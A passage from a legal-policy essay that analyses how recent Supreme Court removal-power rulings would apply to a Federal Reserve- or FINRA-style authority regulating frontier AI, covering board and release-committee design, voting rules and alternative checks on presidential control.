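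Elections that work tolerably well among many banks could work badly among five companies. If the authority copied the Fed's three size groups and the largest AI developer were alone in its group, that developer would choose two directors at every institute, or ten of the forty-five in total. It would also choose one of the six people who vote on each institute's head.

Thomas would reduce this risk by having the developers elect their representatives together and giving independent members a majority of two or three seats. FINRA's board has twelve public members and ten from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority is enough, because public members can gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest. Hiring would also be a problem because, unlike the Reserve Banks, a new authority would have no insiders to promote, and most experts in frontier AI work for the developers.

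The public might not trust even independent institutes, because five institutes for catastrophic dangers would have no reason to examine what AI does to jobs or privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a similar criticism of FARO, that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and protect money for research on rights. The three directors whom the board appoints to each institute could include people from these groups.

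#### A board chosen by the President

Most of the public accountability would come from the seven board members, because voters could at least blame the President and the Senate for choosing them. The members' long terms, like those at the Fed, would keep a President from building a majority quickly.

All of this assumes that the President could not dismiss the members, which is a separate legal question. If the President could, the long terms would offer almost no protection, and seven obedient members would outvote the five institute heads.

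Thomas tries to avoid the problem by letting only the private board remove its members. This would make their jobs safer than those of federal officials, but it might not protect their decisions from a President. Under the plan, the supervising agency must approve every rule and the budget, and can write a rule itself if the private body fails to respond adequately. A President who controlled that agency could therefore block any rule without dismissing anyone. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to certain subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. These limits would make it harder for a President to impose a rule than to stop one.

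#### The release committee

Suppose four board members want to release a model made by a company friendly to the President, and three think it is unsafe. The board alone would release it by 4 to 3. If all five institute heads sided with the three, the committee would refuse by 8 to 4. The best argument for copying the FOMC is that a President would need more than a bare majority of the board.

The same votes could also help the companies. If four board members thought a model was unsafe, but the other three sided with five institute heads who were too close to the developers, the committee would vote 8 to 4 to release it. The more independent the institute heads were of the President, the more it would matter who had chosen them.

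The rule for ties would matter too. Congress could require the committee to approve each powerful model, so that a tie would stop its release, or it could let developers release a model unless the committee blocked it, so that a tie would allow the release.

| Votes for and against release | Approval required | Release allowed unless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 5 | Released | Released |
| 6 to 6 | Held back | Released |
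| 5 to 7 | Held back | Held back |

If releasing a model required approval, five institute heads who favored the industry would need two board members to vote with them. If a model could be released unless the authority voted to block it, they would need only one. Requiring approval therefore protects better against the companies, but it would make it easier for a President to punish one of them, because six votes would be enough to hold back its model instead of seven.

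Release decisions also create a conflict that interest rate decisions do not, because each one targets a single company and often benefits its rivals. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because they want their competitors scrutinized. That same wish could lead a release committee to keep a safe model off the market. Barring directors who work for developers from choosing the institute heads would reduce this danger, but developers would still elect half of the directors who make that choice.

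The public would also find it hard to judge the committee. The FOMC publishes its votes and the minutes of its discussions, but an AI committee would have to keep secret any test that showed how a model could help someone make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a rating, giving the developer a confidential report and classifying the dangerous details. People would then know how each member voted on a model, but they would not always know the reasons.

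A committee of twelve might be too slow in an emergency. Congress could let the chair stop a model without a committee vote for 72 hours, the period in ARI's blueprint. The order would then lapse unless a court extended it. This would briefly give one presidential appointee a good deal of power.

A President might also bypass the release committee. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models without needing an AI regulator. If the department kept that power, the White House could stop a model the committee had approved 12 to 0. Unless Congress limited the use of export controls against approved models, the committee would protect companies from the President only when the President chose to respect its decisions.

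## Whether the Fed exception could cover an AI authority

Congress could try to bring an AI authority under the Fed exception by giving AI powers to the Fed itself or by creating a new body built like the Fed. No court has ruled on either approach. Neither Cook nor Slaughter involved AI, so applying them to an AI authority requires inference.

Some legal writers on AI have already turned to other models, as Mark Thomas did with the FINRA-style body. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, writes that *Slaughter* rules out one of the most popular proposals, an independent federal agency.

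### Giving the powers to the Fed

In footnote 6 of Cook, the Supreme Court did not extend its approval to new regulatory powers that are "attenuated" from monetary policy, and it did not define "attenuated." This limit could apply to AI powers given to the Fed, even though the Fed seems a convenient place for them because its governors are protected from removal and it has its own income.

| AI power | Does the Fed have it now? | Link to monetary policy | Likely result under footnote 6 (inferred) |
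|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the AI that banks use for loans and trading | Yes, for banks it supervises | Indirect | Covered as an existing power |
| Running its own AI for forecasts and payments | Yes | Close | Footnote does not apply, because the Fed regulates no one |
| Stopping AI programs that could set off bank runs, whoever operates them | Not in general | Arguable | Uncertain |
| Licensing powerful models or approving their release | No | Remote | Not covered |

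The Board supervises how banks manage risk, so it could already object if a bank used an AI model that approved overly risky loans. It has far less power over the company that built the model. A law that let the Board license that company would add the kind of power Roberts had in mind.

The third row is harder. If AI agents acting for millions of customers moved deposits out of weak banks within minutes, the Fed would have to lend to those banks or let them fail. A power to pause the agents would therefore support work the Fed already does. A court might accept a narrow version of this power, limited to payments and deposits.

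Congress's instruction that the Fed pursue maximum employment and stable prices does not justify a broader role. Supporters could argue that it does because powerful AI will affect both, but so do minimum wages, tariffs and oil drilling. If affecting jobs and prices were enough, the Fed could regulate most of the economy and footnote 6 would limit nothing.

An AI developer could also sue much more easily than the investors who challenged the FOMC could, because a developer whose license the Board refused would have an obvious injury and plenty of money for lawyers. In the Just Security essay, Menand already expects regulated companies to sue when the Fed next issues a rule that is not directly about overnight interest rates. A dispute over one AI model could then put the governors' protection from removal at risk, and with it the independence of monetary policy.

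Congress could reduce this danger with a fallback clause that moves the AI powers to the Commerce Department, and keeps the governors' protection, if a court finds the two incompatible. The Supreme Court usually strikes down the protection and leaves the powers in place, but Roberts left room in Slaughter to argue in a later case that Congress would have preferred a different result. A fallback clause would be strong evidence of that preference.

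Brookings' *Can the Federal Reserve be split in two?* describes an executive order that seeks to put the Fed's financial regulation, but not its monetary policy, under White House oversight. AI rules would almost certainly fall on the regulatory side. An article in the National Law Review points out that the President can now dismiss the head of most agencies for refusing to send major rules for review. A Fed governor who refused would have more protection, but *Cook* did not settle whether such a refusal counts as cause.

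Using the exception this way would be unwise because the Fed would risk its existing protection to take on AI powers that probably would not be protected.

### A new authority, job by job

A new AI authority would have to qualify for the exception on its own merits. Its eligibility depends heavily on whether it regulates developers, owns computers and models, or decides when models may be released. The table gives inferences, not court holdings.

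| Job | Does it execute a mandate against private parties? | Closest founding-era practice | Does private ownership change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and enforcing rules | Yes | Trading licenses issued under the President's rules | No |
| Owning computers and models | Not if developers are free to go elsewhere | The First Bank, or the federal armories | Possibly |
| Deciding on releases | Yes | Nothing close | No, and it creates a delegation problem |

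#### Rules for developers

An AI regulator would probably need to sue, write binding rules and decide claims. The Congressional Research Service counts all three as executive powers under Slaughter. A regulator that wrote a rule requiring safety tests and fined a developer $10 million for skipping one would be doing much the same work as the Federal Trade Commission.

Early practice does not support making such a regulator independent of the President. In 1790 the First Congress required licenses for a risky business, trade with Native American tribes, and the officials who issued them had to follow rules that the President prescribed.

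Selling stock to the developers would not change this. The authority would still be enforcing federal law against companies, whoever owned its shares.

#### Computers and models

Owning computers is much closer to what the First Bank did. When opponents attacked the Bank as unconstitutional, Alexander Hamilton answered that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". Justice Thomas quoted this in Cook to show that the Bank was not a regulator.

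Suppose an AI authority owns a large data center and rents time on it to developers. It turns away a company whose last model failed a safety test, and the company rents from a commercial provider instead. The authority has only decided how to use its own property. If Congress then banned the training of large models anywhere else, the same refusal would work like denying the company a license.

A property manager can still have a lot of influence. Menand compares the First Bank's power over state banks to Apple's control over which apps companies may sell in its store. An authority with enough scarce chips could similarly persuade developers to accept safety conditions in exchange for access, without the power to punish those who refused.

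But an AI authority would not escape the President's control just because it gave no orders to companies. The postmaster in Myers v. United States provided a service, and the Supreme Court still treated him as an executive officer. A federal data center with a federal manager looks more like a post office than like the First Bank. It also resembles the armories that Congress authorized in 1794, where the government made its own weapons and the President appointed the superintendents.

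Private ownership could matter more here than in the other two jobs. The First Bank's managers were mostly looking after private investors' money. If developers owned the data center and elected most of its directors, its managers could claim to be doing the same. But if the government kept a permanent right to choose most of the directors, then under the Lebron test the corporation would probably count as part of the government for constitutional purposes. The authority would therefore have to accept industry control to get this protection from the President, which would defeat much of the reason for creating it.

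#### Release decisions

Interest rate decisions and model release decisions differ legally, despite their resemblance. The FOMC trades with willing sellers, while a release committee acts directly against a private party when it forbids a particular company to sell its product.

The closest early precedent for a safety test may be the inspection of coins. A 1792 law had the Chief Justice and several senior officials oversee a yearly check that the new Mint's coins contained the right amount of gold and silver. This precedent does not support the case for a release committee, because these officials were checking the government's own product. Roberts also thought the President could have removed them from that work, as with the Sinking Fund Commission.

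Private stockholders would make a release committee's position worse. They would invite the objection that Congress had let one group of companies decide what another company may sell, and an order to a developer would still not be a business decision.

### The best case for coverage

The Supreme Court has not ruled out other exceptions. The majority in Cook did not answer Justice Barrett's question about other historical exceptions, and in Slaughter Roberts called the Fed "one example" of a body that might fall outside the general rule, which allows for others. But Barrett was criticizing the majority, and neither she nor Roberts proposed an exception for anything like AI.

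The method Roberts used in Cook is more useful to an AI authority than the outcome of the case. He borrowed a test from United States v. Rahimi, a 2024 gun-rights decision. Under that test, the modern rule only has to be consistent with the principle behind the old one.

A lawyer for the AI authority would describe that principle broadly. Hamilton wanted the First Bank's directors to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". A President who controlled the most capable AI systems might face worse temptations, such as using those systems to watch opponents or influence an election. The lawyer would argue that if the founders could keep the power to create money away from the government of the day, Congress may do the same with a technology that is even easier to abuse.

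Menand thinks the exception could grow in a similar way. He imagines future majorities extending it first to bodies that mainly decide cases, and then perhaps to the Federal Communications Commission or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. He also describes the opposite possibility, in which the Fed loses its enforcement powers, then its power to write rules, and finally its protection.

The three justices who dissented in Slaughter would probably uphold an AI authority's protection from removal, so its lawyers would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh have accepted one exception, and Barrett has asked about others, but none of the three has given much reason to expect their support.

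An authority that only managed property would have a separate argument that does not need the Fed exception. Roberts kept one part of Humphrey's Executor, under which an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not answer to the President. Justice Thomas joined that part of Roberts's opinion, and his account of the early Banks in Cook would help any body that really resembled them. This is the authority's strongest argument, but it covers the authority only as an owner of computers, and Myers, which held that the President could remove a postmaster, remains a serious obstacle.

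### The best case against

The principle Roberts stated in Cook was about money, and an AI authority would have no tradition of its own. Its defenders could rely on the Fed's tradition only by describing it so generally that it no longer had anything to do with banking.

The broad version of the principle would also protect the Federal Trade Commission, which lost in Slaughter. A court that accepted that version would have to explain why the Commission did not qualify, or begin to undo Slaughter.

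More recent precedents can't substitute for founding-era ones. In Slaughter, the dissenters pointed to the dozens of protected commissions Congress created over the past century. Roberts answered with INS v. Chadha (1983), in which the Court struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel an agency's action without passing a law. Congress had enacted nearly 300 such provisions over fifty years, and their popularity made the Court more suspicious of them.

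According to a second article in the National Law Review, the Slaughter dissent named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that the ruling could affect. The commission regulates a dangerous technology that needs expert judgment, as an AI regulator would. If the commission does not get an exception, an AI regulator would need to explain why its own work was different.

Calling the authority "quasi-private" would not help it qualify for the exception either, because the Court rejected "quasi" categories in Slaughter. Kavanaugh's fear of economic turmoil would not apply, since no market yet depends on the independence of an AI authority.

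#### Military and intelligence uses

The President's case for controlling an AI authority would be strongest where AI has military uses. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and in Cook, Justice Thomas cited earlier decisions under which Congress cannot restrict some presidential powers.

Suppose the Defense Department wants a new model to help plan operations, and a release committee refuses by 8 to 4. The President would argue that Congress had put officials chosen partly by private companies between the commander in chief and the armed forces. Congress can refuse to fund a weapon and forbid some uses by law, but it would have a much weaker legal case if it gave a military decision to people the President could not dismiss.

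This conflict would come up often, because the same test can serve both civilian safety and national security. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body that evaluates frontier models to produce findings that are national security assets. They worry that mishandling these findings could turn the body into part of the intelligence community without that community's safeguards.

Congress could exempt military and intelligence systems from the authority's decisions. That would remove the President's best constitutional objection, but also leave the President free to use the systems that are probably most dangerous if misused.

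### Voters chosen by developers

An exception that protects the authority's officials from at-will removal by the president would not settle who may appoint them or who may hold the authority's powers. Both questions are difficult if the authority copies the FOMC by giving votes to the heads of institutes where AI developers elect some of the directors.

The Washington board's approval of the institute heads might count as an appointment, as with Reserve Bank presidents. But that would suffice only if the heads are inferior officers, and the arguments for treating FOMC members as inferior officers apply poorly to them. A vote to hold back a model affects a particular company, as the cancellation of a patent did in Arthrex, so a court would be more likely to require that a superior be able to review it.

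Congress could satisfy Arthrex by letting the seven board members overturn the release committee, but this would remove the main benefit of copying the FOMC. If four board members wanted to release a friendly company's model and lost 8 to 4 in the committee, they could then overturn that decision 4 to 3 in a board vote.

The second difficulty is that developers would help choose people who rule on their rivals' products. If the institute heads count as private, any release decision that depended on their votes would conflict with Carter Coal, which forbids letting some companies govern their competitors. If they count as public, a challenger could cite the 2016 appeals court decision that Amtrak, even as a governmental body, had too large a commercial stake to regulate the freight railroads. A court might still accept the institute heads as public officials, because their conflict of interest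 would be weaker than Amtrak's as long as their pay did not depend on the developers' profits.

Domenic Powell notes that Justice Alito also saw a problem in Amtrak's board members not having sworn an oath to support the Constitution. Congress could easily require an oath from the institute heads, but that would be further evidence that they hold public office and that the Appointments Clause applies to them.

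The safest fix for both problems is to have the President nominate all twelve voters and the Senate confirm them. The institutes could still test models and publish advice but would no longer share in the final decision.

### Protections that do not need the exception

Congress can limit a President's control over AI without protecting agency leaders from removal. Opinions differ on how urgently it needs to do so. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects only a relatively minor increase in executive power. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, is more worried about what a President can do with several agencies at once. A company that survived an investigation by one agency might face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution by a third. AI developers seem especially exposed to this because they need chips, electricity and permission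 to export.

#### Limits written into law

A statute can forbid an AI agency from considering a developer's political views or running its models for domestic surveillance. The President can dismiss an official who obeys such a law but cannot make the forbidden act legal. Roberts cited Youngstown (1952), among other cases, to show that a President "is not all powerful." In that case, the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

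Precise limits work better than vague ones. If the law lets an agency block any "unsafe" model, a President can press for a convenient reading of the word. If the law lets the agency block only models that fail a published test, there is less to argue about, although the test may go out of date quickly.

Even a precise law does little to prevent selective leniency. Slaughter repeats the principle that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue people who break the law, so a President could tell the agency to leave a friendly developer alone. Congress would also be safer banning a particular use of AI than banning presidential supervision, because it is unclear after Slaughter whether other provisions that make agencies independent will survive.

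#### Joint approvals

Congress could require two officials to approve an order, just as it requires both the Fed's Board and the Treasury Secretary to approve an emergency lending program. For example, the secretaries of commerce and energy might both have to agree before the government blocked an AI model. This would stop one official from acting alone and give a second the chance to refuse publicly.

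Requiring a second official's signature would not stop a President who was willing to replace both signers. It would have made Andrew Jackson's withdrawal of the Second Bank's deposits slower and more embarrassing, but he could have dismissed the second official as well as the Treasury Secretary.

An approval from outside the executive branch is stronger. A federal judge, whom the President cannot dismiss, could decide whether the evidence justified extending an emergency order. But a judge can only apply a legal standard to the facts of a case and cannot run AI policy. Congress cannot reserve the second approval for itself. Under Chadha, it would have to pass a law to overturn the agency's decision, and the President could veto that law.

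#### Reports and tests for Congress

Reports to Congress can expose favoritism that the agency would prefer to hide, but reporting alone does not stop an agency from acting. The reporting rule in the Second Bank's charter, for example, did not prevent the government from withdrawing its deposits.

Congress could get more independent information by creating its own testing office. Roberts wrote in Slaughter that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office is an existing example. Federal law lets Congress remove that agency's head by joint resolution, for listed reasons and after a hearing, but does not let the President do so alone. The National Law Review article that mentions the nuclear commission says there is little room for such bodies, so the office would have to limit itself mostly to investigating and providing information.

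Such an office could test a model, find that the model helps people make weapons, and tell Congress even if the White House had praised it. It could not block the release or fine the developer. It probably could not sue a developer that refused it access, because the Supreme Court treats lawsuits to enforce federal law as executive power. Congress would have to use its own subpoenas or make access a condition of federal contracts, which the executive branch administers.

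#### Protection for the testers

Slaughter may not apply to the people who do the testing. An analysis in Lawfare argues that separate precedents govern inferior officers and ordinary employees, and that the ruling is best read as covering only principal officers. It concedes that Roberts never stated this limit clearly.

On that reading, Congress could still forbid an agency to dismiss a scientist for reporting that a model had failed. The agency's head could overrule the scientist's recommendation, but the result would remain on record. This protection is limited, as Gorsuch mentions, because civil service law does not cover some policymaking jobs and a President can try to move more jobs into that category. Congress could close the gap by naming the testers' positions in the statute.

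#### Court review

Developers could challenge an order in court. In Cook, Roberts wrote that people may often ask a court to stop a public officer's harmful act even if Congress has not given them a specific right to sue. Justice Thomas disagreed at length, so Congress would do better to put a right to sue in the statute.

Court review is good at stopping a President from punishing a company but worse at stopping favors. If the agency blocked a critic's model but approved an equally risky one from a supporter, the critic would have an injury and a comparison to show the judge. But people who feared that the supporter's model was dangerous would struggle to prove a specific injury before it caused harm.

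Delay also weakens this protection. A developer that expected to earn $500 million a month from its model would lose $3 billion during a six-month lawsuit, even if it won, unless the judge suspended the order in the meantime. Some companies would give in to the White House rather than sue.

#### A private body without public power

Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that *Slaughter* proved the need for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI systems. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that develops AI policies, and so has an interest in the answer. The legal logic is sound as long as these organizations only give opinions, because the President cannot dismiss the head of a private organization, and an organization that gives no orders uses no executive power.

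A private body can publish a finding that the White House dislikes, and customers or insurers may act on it, but the body cannot make a developer cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They recommend multi-year agreements that tie access and funding together, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one.

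A private body would lose some of its independence if Congress made its rules binding. The President probably could not dismiss the members of Mark Thomas's proposed board, if it really is private. But the agency overseeing the board could veto new members as well as rules, and the private nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to approve the rules. The doctrine also applies to enforcement. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the expulsion. An AI body on the same model would probably have to wait for a federal agency's review before shutting a developer out of the market, and the President can now dismiss the people who run that agency.
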